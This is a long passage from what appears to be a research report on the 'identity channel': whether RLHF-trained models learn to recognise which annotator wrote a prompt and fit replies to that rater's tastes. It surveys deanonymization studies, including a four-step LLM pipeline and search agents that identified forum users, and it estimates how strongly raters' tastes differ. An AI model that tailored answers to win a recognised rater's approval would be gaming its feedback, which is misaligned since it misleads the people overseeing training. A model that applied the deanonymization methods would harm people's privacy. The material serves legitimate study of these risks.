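Outsiders can't search these models' training data to see whose writing it contains. Desai and colleagues therefore gave the models only a person's name or username and asked them to rate how familiar it was from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of its success at identifying users than how active the users were. These are only correlations, and prolific people may also write more distinctively. But it is hard to see how a model could name someone who wasn't in its training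 data.

More reasoning helps mainly when the writer is slightly familiar to the model. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort according to the paper's table, or 44% according to its text. Accuracy stayed near 89% for very familiar accounts. For unfamiliar accounts, it was zero at every setting except the maximum, where it was 8%.

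Most crowdworkers are probably near the bottom of this scale. They may have published little under a name or a consistent username, and their work for a developer usually isn't on the web. A scientist hired to write hard questions could be an exception, as could an annotator who posts on Reddit every day. Even then, a name is useful to the model only if the model has also learned something about which replies that person prefers.

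### Linking accounts through search

A model that can search doesn't need to know the person already. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched people on the professional network LinkedIn to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They started with people who had linked the two accounts themselves and removed the names and links. The attack then had four steps:

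1. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. A search over embeddings of the summaries found the 100 forum accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model chose the likeliest match or none, and a stronger one checked the choice.
4. The attack kept only matches above a set level of confidence.

The attack tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 forum accounts. At 99% precision, it found 45% of the people, while an older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%. At 90% precision, the attack found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The embedding search alone fell from 48% to 27%.

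The amount of shared material mattered more. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, Lermen and colleagues split each person's activity into two profiles and tried to match them. They matched 3% of people whose profiles had only one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more, again at 90% precision.

Lermen and colleagues also gave agents web access to search for people's real identities, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The agents identified 67% of 338 Hacker News users. By the researchers' own judgement, the agents also identified 9 of 33 scientists, each of whom had described their work in a single conversation with Anthropic's interviewing software.

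These methods rely mostly on what people say about themselves, whereas stylometry tries to exclude that information. The Hacker News results probably overstate how well the methods work on people who are trying to stay anonymous, because someone who links their accounts openly has less reason to be careful. But the results do show that a model can identify an unfamiliar person if it has other text by that person to compare with.

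### Recognising a repeat contributor

A developer's training data may include hundreds of prompts by an annotator who is unknown on the web. The model then has many examples of that annotator's writing, and far fewer people to tell apart than it would on the web. Suppose a prompt contains three independent clues, each of which fits one writer in ten. Together they fit one writer in a thousand. Among a billion people who have written something online, about a million would fit all three clues. Among 200 annotators, probably only the one who wrote the prompt would.

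Training on a person's text leaves a trace of that person in the model. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, each copy of GPT-2 predicted unseen text by the author it was trained on better than the other copies did. This was enough to identify the author correctly in all eight cases. But each copy learned from whole books by one author, whereas annotators' prompts are mixed together to train a single model.

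*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) studied models fine-tuned on many people's data. An attacker who could only query the model, using a few samples of someone's writing, could often tell whether that person's data had been used in the fine-tuning. The samples didn't have to be in the training data. The easiest people to detect were outliers, people whose examples shared recognisable features, and people who had contributed a large fraction of the data. A productive annotator with a distinctive style could fit all three descriptions. The attack shows that an outsider can detect traces of a person's data in the model, but it doesn't show that the model uses those traces when it answers.

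In ordinary training, nobody tells the model which prompts share an author, but the text partly reveals it. Pham and colleagues used standard clustering methods to sort anonymous conversations into groups. For each conversation, they measured what share of its group came from the same user and what share of that user's conversations were in the group. The combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for random groups. A model trained on ratings may not need such groups, since it could be enough that similar prompts tend to come with similar choices.

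Short prompts are still hard to attribute, even when a model has already seen many prompts by the same annotator. A new prompt may have only 45 words, and at that length a recurring subject or an odd spelling is likely to be more useful for identifying the writer than the rate of any function word.

### Guessing traits instead of identities

A model can also guess what kind of person wrote a prompt without seeing any earlier text by that person. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) reports that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. Their first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and their top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models could also infer political views, even from posts on general subjects, though they did better on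 subjects close to politics.

A single conversation with a chatbot reveals much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to pick one option for each of seven traits of the writer. The conversations came from PRISM, a collection in which participants from 75 countries chose between replies to their own prompts. The model answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. The baseline always gives the most common answer.

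| Trait | Kimi K2.6, correct | Most common answer, correct |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70% | 59% |
| Gender | 59% | 50% |
| Religion | 59% | 60% |
| Marital status | 58% | 59% |
| Age group | 51% | 53% |
| Ethnicity | 68% | 73% |
| Education | 33% | 60% |

Kimi K2.6 beat the baseline only on English proficiency and gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of two smaller models. The classifiers usually beat the baselines in some later layers, but not by enough to be reliable. The amount of text probably explains the contrast with Reddit, where a profile can contain years of remarks about someone's home and work. Models stronger than Kimi might also do better.

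Replies can change with a user's apparent views even when the user hasn't stated a political affiliation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT in conversations with invented users of different politics and found that its answers leaned towards the views the users' messages implied. ChatGPT could do this without any idea of who the user was.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found something similar when they added requests for advice to the end of real conversations. Where a model's recommended salary differed significantly between groups of users, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations, and the topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's traits did.

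## Who writes the prompt and who rates the replies

The identity channel requires the same person to write the prompt and rate the replies. In some feedback datasets people rated replies to their own prompts, in others strangers rated them, and a few datasets include both. The datasets also differ in how much each person contributed and how freely raters could follow their own taste, which affects how much a model could gain from recognising each person.

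### Authors who rated replies to their own prompts

The best-documented example of people rating replies to their own prompts is Anthropic's data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The project collected about 162,000 comparisons, typically about four per conversation. In 118,000, the crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better reply. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so these choices show what each worker considered harmful rather than what they liked.

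A small group did most of the work. When Anthropic's researchers decided which workers to keep, they looked at the most prolific ones, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole project and the 20 contributed equally, each of them supplied

162,000 × 0.8 / 20 ≈ 6,500 comparisons,

or about 1,600 conversations. Neither assumption can be quite right, because the workforce changed during the project and some workers must have been busier than others.

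Still, another calculation gives a similar result. The researchers sent their high-priority tasks to about 30 selected workers, roughly half of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Those 15 or so people usually made 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons. If the group made all 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, those 15 averaged 6,300 to 6,700 each, and the others, from the freelancing site Upwork, averaged 1,200 to 1,600. The workers made more choices than this, because the researchers discarded comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference.

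*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the total number of annotators in this dataset as 115. If 20 of them made 80% of the comparisons, the other 95 made about 340 each on average.

The workers' messages were short. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, gives an average of about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness data. But 6,500 messages of that average length contain more than 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel.

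Each of the 20 workers would have supplied about 4% of the data on average. That is close to the average share of the top five annotators in MultiNLI, whom BERT recognised poorly, and far below the shares of the top annotators in CommonsenseQA, whom it recognised well. But Anthropic's workers chose their own subjects, and there were fewer colleagues a model could confuse them with.

Meta used self-rating on a larger scale. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, compared replies from two versions of the model and recorded how strongly they preferred one. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns. Even if Meta had employed 1,000 annotators, they would have averaged about 1,400 comparisons each. Meta also trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so any personal habits in those comparisons could have influenced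 Llama 2.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected preferences for Llama 3 in a similar way to Llama 2, so its annotators probably still rated replies to their own prompts. They could also edit the reply they had chosen, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals. Anthropic had given its Upwork workers the same option late in its project, which affected less than 10% of the data from that phase. An edit shows the model how the rater would have written part of the reply, as well as which reply they preferred.

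PRISM spreads the work much more evenly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and asked each for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The median participant made 19 comparisons, which gives a model little opportunity to learn one person's style. But what people write about their values and controversial subjects may reveal a lot about which replies they will like.

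People also commonly rate replies to their own prompts outside paid annotation. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Lambert describes similar choices in ChatGPT, where users have chosen between two replies, and in the image generator Midjourney, whose makers train on the images users select. Other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let users rate a single reply instead of comparing two. Methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train on these ratings directly. Companies may instead use votes and ratings only to evaluate their models.

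Most users of a popular product probably each contribute a tiny share of its votes, so their individual habits would be hard for a model to learn. But a product with accounts may give the model a user's earlier conversations or saved preferences, in which case the model doesn't need to recognise the user from their writing.

### Raters who judged other people's prompts

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, separated prompt writing from rating. The researchers took prompts that chatbot users had already written from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators judged the replies independently. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and the finished dataset has 40,476 samples, so the average annotator judged between 19 and 32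 of them, plus some that the researchers later discarded.

The raters did not write these prompts, but a prompt can still indicate which workforce rated the replies. The vendor Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another vendor, Translated, supplied them for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's raters most often called one reply better than the other, while Translated's ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. In either case, a model could learn to expect ratings near a tie when a prompt is in Korean.

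Several other datasets have the same basic structure. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two, MultiPref with 10,000 pairs of replies and HelpSteer2 with 12,000. In both, most of the prompts came from real users. Volunteers for OpenAssistant, a 2023 dataset, wrote prompts, wrote replies and ranked replies as separate tasks, so several people could contribute to one conversation.

The rater can also be a language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave language models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples, and had them judge pairs of replies. Such raters have biases too. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own replies. But if the same model judges the replies to everyone's prompts, recognising who wrote a prompt doesn't reveal who will judge the reply. Recognising the author could still help the model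 being trained get a higher rating if the judge favours replies that fit the author's apparent views.

### Mixed designs

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, on some prompts submitted by customers and others written by annotators. Only with the annotator-written prompts could someone have rated replies to a prompt they wrote themselves.

Zhang and colleagues combined the roles differently in Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Each annotator first responded to prepared prompts, then wrote their own. A language model drafted the 1,146 prepared prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. For both kinds of prompt, annotators chose among four replies and wrote every follow-up message themselves.

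When someone other than the annotator wrote the opening prompt, the first comparison contains none of the annotator's writing. From the second turn on, the annotator rates replies to their own messages, and a model that sees the whole conversation could use any traces of the annotator in those messages.

At least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much their choices differ on the same text. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, compared with an estimated 1,600 for each of Anthropic's most prolific workers.

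| Dataset | Author of the prompt | Rater | People | Comparisons per person | Rater IDs in released data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworker | Same crowdworker | 115 | About 6,500 for each of the top 20 (estimate) | No |
| Llama 2 | Annotator | Same annotator | – | – | – |
| PRISM | Participant | Same participant | 1,500 | Median 19 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | Language model for some opening prompts, otherwise annotator | The annotator in the conversation | 3,603 | Median 67 | Yes |
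| HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot user | Three to five other people | Over 6,400 | About 19 to 32 on average (estimate) | – |

Anthropic's researchers could evidently tell their workers apart, since they knew which ones were the most prolific, but the released data doesn't show which worker made each comparison. Outsiders therefore can't split the data so that no worker appears in both the training and test sets, though a model could still learn to recognise individual workers from their examples.

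### How much room raters had for their own taste

The identity channel also requires raters to differ in their preferences, so the selection and instruction of raters matter as well as the assignment of roles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes for ratings. Raters may choose as the developers would. They may provide evidence, for example about whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

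Coyne's main example of annotators standing in for the developers is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tested applicants on how well their choices matched the researchers' and generally turned away those who agreed less than 75% of the time. This screening should have made the annotators' tastes more alike. But Coyne points out that the instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs without making clear whose standards to apply. Some annotators may have applied their own standards and others what they took to be the company's, so people who had passed the same test could still differ.

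Anthropic gave its workers more discretion, mostly letting them decide for themselves what counted as helpful, and selected them for their writing rather than for agreement with anyone. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time; chance would have given 50%. Those comparisons may have been unusually hard, and the disagreements could reflect carelessness as well as personal taste. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their selected workers in a shared chat channel, which may have brought the workers' judgements closer together. Even so, distinctive writers, personal standards and thousands of comparisons per person are close to ideal conditions for the identity channel.

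Zhang and colleagues wanted to study how preferences differ, so they told annotators to rely only on their own opinions. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the three judgements of each sample that agreed most, and dropped the sample if even those three were far apart. A reward model trained on these averages learns little about any one rater's taste.

### Why developers let authors rate

The most practical reason for having the same person write the prompt and rate the replies is that when the model offers two replies, someone must choose one before the conversation can continue. Lambert considers conversations of several turns impractical if the prompt writer can't make that choice, because someone else would have to make it in real time.

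Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing existing conversations. They kept the users' messages, had other models write new replies for the earlier turns, and asked for a judgement only on the last turn. A user's follow-up could then refer to something that the new reply didn't contain. They checked about 100 of these conversations and found that this was rare.

Self-rating is also efficient. Anthropic's workers already knew the conversation and made about four comparisons during it. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the text before the final reply averaged about 2,600 characters, and each of the three to five annotators had to read it to make a single judgement.

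People who write a prompt may also judge the replies better because they know what they wanted. Someone who asks for help with an email to a landlord knows how angry it should sound, whereas a stranger has to guess. In a separate survey, 15,000 people chose between replies to prepared prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these participants might have applied different criteria to replies to their own prompts.

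Having annotators write prompts also provides a steady supply of new ones. Meta chose simple comparisons between two replies mainly because this let it collect the widest range of prompts, and its annotators wrote more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved. But this benefit is not a reason to have annotators rate the replies to their own prompts.

Self-rating also suited the way Anthropic's researchers checked quality, because they found it easier to judge a worker's writing than the worker's choices. They tried peer review, in which workers read each other's conversations and gave their own rating for each comparison, but it didn't help. Workers who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement from reviewers, so agreement was a poor measure of quality. The researchers then tried judging workers by how well they performed as reviewers, but the results didn't match the researchers'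 own spot checks. The trial was about how to grade workers and didn't test whether the reviewers' choices would have trained a better model.

The author has to choose between two replies to keep the conversation going, but that choice doesn't have to go into the training data. A developer could have someone else rate the same replies later. The developer would then have to pay a second person to read the conversation, and would lose whatever the author knew about the request.

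### What developers have disclosed about current practice

The most detailed accounts from 2025 and 2026 are of datasets that companies released for others to use. Meta collected Community Alignment in April and May 2025 and again in September and October 2025. Zhang and colleagues report its instructions, the hourly pay of $28 to $90, the number of conversations per person and the checks that led them to remove more than 350 annotators. Wang and colleagues publish the guidelines for their dataset and the countries its raters came from. Neither dataset reliably shows how a company trains its own commercial assistant.

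Lambert gives the broadest picture for commercial assistants in the September 2026 version of his book. Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. In a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers also pay people to write prompts, and Lambert notes that collecting prompts is sometimes a separate problem from comparing replies. This suggests that some developers divide the work, though it doesn't show how many.

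Lambert calls industrial work on human feedback closed. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, but Lambert says outsiders don't know exactly how the spec translates into data collection. Coyne surveyed influential papers on human feedback and found that technical reports often explain the choice of annotators and instructions only partly or not at all.

Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Specialists may agree more often than crowdworkers on questions with a clear answer, which could make it harder to tell who gave a rating. But if only a few experts in a narrow field write the prompts and rate the replies, each of them is easier to recognise.

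To estimate how strong the channel could be in a current assistant, an outsider would need to know at least how many people rate its replies, how unevenly they share the work, and how often they rate replies to their own prompts. Anthropic published enough to estimate all three for its 2022 project.

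## How far ratings depend on who the rater is

Recognising a rater helps a model only if raters would choose differently from one another in ways the model can predict. Some datasets record who gave each rating, so researchers can measure this by comparing a model given both the text and the rater's identity with one given only the text.

### Adding the rater to the preference formula

The standard reward model gives each reply a single score for everyone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that this treats all raters as if they shared the same preferences. They describe two ways to relax the assumption. One adds a reliability number β for each rater u:

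P(u prefers A to B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If A leads by one point, a rater with a β of 2 chooses it 88% of the time and a rater with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. Both prefer A, so a policy that could distinguish the two raters would gain nothing by answering them differently.

The other approach gives each rater preferences of their own. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a model that learns a common set of features of replies and a short list of weights for each person. Nobody has to name the features, because the model works them out from people's choices. With a score s that all raters share, a simple version is

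r_u(x, y) = s(x, y) + w_u · f(x, y)

where f(x, y) lists the reply's features and w_u lists rater u's weights on them. These personal scores then take the place of r in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, A has 300 words and B has 100. Two invented raters, Ana and Ben, feel differently about length:

| Rater | A's shared lead | Weight on length | Personal term | A's total lead | Chance of choosing A |
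|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Ben | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 × 2 = −1.5 | −1.0 | 27% |

If Ana and Ben each make half the choices, A wins 54% of the time. A model that can't tell the two raters apart does best by always predicting A, and is right that often. A model that can tell them apart predicts A for Ana and B for Ben, and is right 77% of the time.

Now suppose Ben doesn't care about length. He chooses A 62% of the time, and A is the best guess for both of them. Knowing the rater makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't change which reply the model should give. The identity channel therefore needs raters whose tastes differ enough to reverse some choices.

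### Labels on a single text

Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which people label a single text rather than choose between two replies. In 2023, Deng and colleagues gave each annotator a learned vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training to help predict that person's labels. BERT-base received this vector along with the text. The researchers tested the model on new labels from annotators in the training data, and separately on labels from annotators who were not in it.

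| Task | Annotators | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with vector | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |
| Emotion | 82 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 1,059 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Language inference | 496 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Hate speech | 819 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |

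For known annotators, the gain over the text-only model ranged from 13 points on sentiment to less than one on hate speech. The amount of data per person doesn't explain the difference, since the sentiment annotators had labelled an average of 41 texts each and the emotion annotators 2,361. For new annotators, the text-only model did at least as well on every task.

These gains probably overstate what a model could learn from comparisons. Someone who calls nearly every text "very negative" is easy to predict, and a learned vector can capture that habit. In a comparison, the same habit would lower both replies' scores equally and cancel out.

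Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, asked whether knowing the individual annotator or their demographics is more useful for predicting ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, on 147,297 labels by 2,614 annotators. The annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

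For annotators in the training data, the demographic details helped a little and the ID helped much more. Adding the details to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither the details nor the ID gave noticeably better results than the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic descriptions had helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the descriptions had worked as IDs. Predictions for annotators who shared a common profile did not consistently improve. This suggests that a model would benefit more from recognising the individual who wrote a prompt than from guessing what kind of person they are.

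Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) got the opposite result in *When the Majority is Wrong*. Adding rater IDs gave worse predictions than using the text alone, as plain-text IDs had for Deng and colleagues, while adding demographics gave better ones. The difference may come from the models or the datasets.

### Choices between replies

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early test that OpenAI ran on comparisons for InstructGPT. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups with about the same amount of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward model predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers it was trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. An appendix swaps the two figures, probably by mistake, since a reward model is unlikely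 to be better at predicting the choices of labellers it wasn't trained on.

Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model kept about seven-eighths of its advantage over guessing on new labellers. Most of what it had learned evidently applied to them too. But this doesn't show that the labellers had the same tastes. The reward model wasn't told who had made each choice, so opposite tastes like Ana's and Ben's would have partly cancelled out in training, leaving it equally poor at predicting known and new labellers. OpenAI had also selected these labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers.

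A more direct test is to train one model on everyone's choices and another that also knows who made them, then ask the same people which they prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this with the PRISM data, in which participants had rated replies to their own prompts. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and compared four versions:

- The pooled version trained on all participants' choices without knowing who had made them.
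- The personalised version trained on the same choices and also learned a vector for each participant, which it received in front of the prompt.
- The prompted version had no further training but received a written description of the participant.
- The base version was the original Llama model.

Two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned and talked to all four models without knowing which was which. They first entered a prompt and chose the best of the four replies.

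| Version | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% |
| Pooled | 28.5% |
| Base | 22.0% |
| Prompted | 17.7% |

Training on everyone's choices accounted for most of the improvement over the base version. The personalised version would win an estimated 53% of direct contests with the pooled one, an advantage that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). When participants rated the full conversations on a 100-point scale, the personalised version scored a statistically significant 1.5 points higher than the pooled one. The prompted version did badly largely because its replies were the shortest.

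The pooled version may already have been partly personalised. Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled choices can learn which replies suit which kinds of prompt. It could have learned some participants' tastes this way without receiving an ID. If so, the small gap between the two versions understates how much the participants' tastes differed. The experiment can't show by how much, because the researchers didn't train a version on PRISM choices with the link between prompt and rater removed.

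Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for personal tastes in the original PRISM ratings. They measured 12 features of 29,347 replies and estimated how much each of 1,396 participants' ratings depended on them. There were stable differences in how much weight participants gave to several features, most clearly length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when those comments came from earlier conversations. Participants' answers to a general survey about what they valued in a reply did not predict this weight.

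Knowing who the rater was still hardly improved predictions of held-out choices. The gain was at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of everyone's choices. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to having too little data (a median of six conversations per participant) to estimate each person's weights well.

A rough calculation shows how much the amount of data matters. Liu, Shi and Sun give a formula for the information in a comparison. With one feature, a typical gap of one unit between the two replies and choices that are close to even, the standard error of a rater's weight after n comparisons is about

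2 / √n

A weight of 0.4 would raise the chance of choosing the longer reply from 50% to 60%. After 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, the standard error is 0.46, so this preference would be hard to distinguish from estimation error. After 6,500 comparisons, the estimated number for each of Anthropic's most prolific workers in 2022, the standard error is about 0.025, and the preference would be easy to detect. Real comparisons contain more features and aren't fully independent, so a model would need more data than this. But weak results on PRISM don't rule out strong ones for a worker with thousands of comparisons.

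Other personalised reward models have done little better on PRISM. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) kept only the comparisons most likely to depend on taste, selecting prompts that a language model classed as suitable for personalisation and pairs of replies on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. Three existing methods that learn from a user's earlier choices predicted between 54% and 58% of the remaining choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

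A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 54.4% with no information about the user and 57.8% when given some of the user's earlier choices. Given the user's demographics instead, it scored 53.9%, no better than with no information. *EXACT* (2026) reports accuracies of 49.6% to 58.9% for separate reward models fitted to each PRISM user, depending on the underlying language model. Current methods can therefore infer only a little about a person's taste from a few choices.

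### Stable taste and noise

Raters who disagree don't necessarily have different tastes. Suppose two people have identical tastes, but each picks the reply they like less a quarter of the time, through haste or indecision. They will agree on

0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 63%

of comparisons, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers in 2022.

To separate taste from noise, a researcher can have people judge the same pair again later. In this example, each person would agree with their own earlier choices 63% of the time, no more often than with the other person's. If people have stable tastes of their own, they should agree with themselves more often than with each other. A model can use only these stable tastes, since knowing who someone is doesn't help predict a random slip.

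PRISM happens to include cases where a participant rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 such cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 of the cases and seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot in another 14. In one of those 14, the participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54.

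Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is. Of 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair rated by one person, about 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. But the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if some participants contributed many consistent pairs, and the 56% may be based on very few pairs per person.

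Participants also rated up to four replies side by side, so a greeting's score could have depended on the replies beside it. Having people choose between two replies avoids some of these shifts in how they use a scale.

Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of differently worded requests, with the same meaning within each pair. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

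*PRISM-X* provides another measure of noise. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in the same session, but they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. Even a perfect model of a participant's tastes would probably have failed to predict many of these rankings.

Annotators can also differ consistently because they interpret the instructions differently, even if their tastes are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. For a developer, this is a flaw in the instructions, but a model that recognised the two annotators could exploit it as easily as a difference in taste.

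### Identifying someone from ratings alone

A single choice reveals almost nothing about who made it, but a series of choices can form a pattern. Suppose one rater chooses the longer reply 70% of the time and another 50% of the time. A set of ten choices, seven of them for the longer reply, is 2.3 times as likely to come from the first rater. With 50 choices, 35 of them for the longer reply, the ratio is

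(0.7 / 0.5)^35 × (0.3 / 0.5)^15 ≈ 61

so the first rater is by far the better guess, even though neither rater has written a word.

The best-known demonstration of this principle used about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, which Netflix had published with numbers in place of names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) assumed that an attacker already knew a little about one subscriber's ratings. Their method scored every record by how well it matched, gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and accepted the best match only if it was clearly ahead of the second best. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to pick out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. They also compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and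 found two apparent matches.

Someone who rates a model's replies is harder to identify than someone in the Netflix data. Much of the information in that data came from which films people had watched and when they had rated them, especially if the films were obscure. If a developer assigns comparisons at random, the list of items a person rated doesn't reflect their interests, which leaves only their choices. Each choice between two replies gives at most one bit of information, so singling out one of 200 raters takes at least eight choices, and in practice far more, because most people agree on many comparisons.

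Still, past labels alone can help a lot in predicting how someone will label new texts. Deng and colleagues also tested a vector calculated only from an annotator's other labels. On sentiment, it raised BERT's accuracy for known annotators from 47.1% to 62.9%, slightly more than the vector learned for each annotator did.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested a baseline that received the annotator's ID and the text's ID but not the text itself. It was generally the worst of their models, but on ratings of communication between doctors and patients it beat a version of Llama that received the text. The test texts were new, so the baseline had little information except each annotator's past ratings. Both results come from labels on a scale, where an annotator's habit of scoring high or low helps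 a model predict ratings more than it would in comparisons.

Researchers seem to have discussed the risk of identifying annotators more than they have tested it. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, modelled 5,002 individual annotators and acknowledged that such models raise privacy concerns. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that re-identifying annotators takes substantial prior knowledge and effort if their IDs are random and the data doesn't tie them closely to institutions or times. An attacker would need a second set of judgements by the same person under their own name, like the IMDb ratings, and few annotators have published one.

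Each Netflix rating also came with a subscriber ID, which linked it to that subscriber's other ratings. A policy in ordinary training gets no such ID, so it relies mainly on the traces that raters leave in prompts they wrote themselves.

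## How training can turn recognition into replies fitted to the rater

If prompts reveal who wrote them and raters differ in taste, training can produce a model that answers different raters differently. This can happen even if the data contains no names and the developers don't want it.

### The reply with the highest expected approval

Training on ratings pushes a policy towards the replies that raters are most likely to approve. For a prompt x, the best reply y by this standard is the one that maximises

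Σ_r p(r | x) × u_r(x, y)

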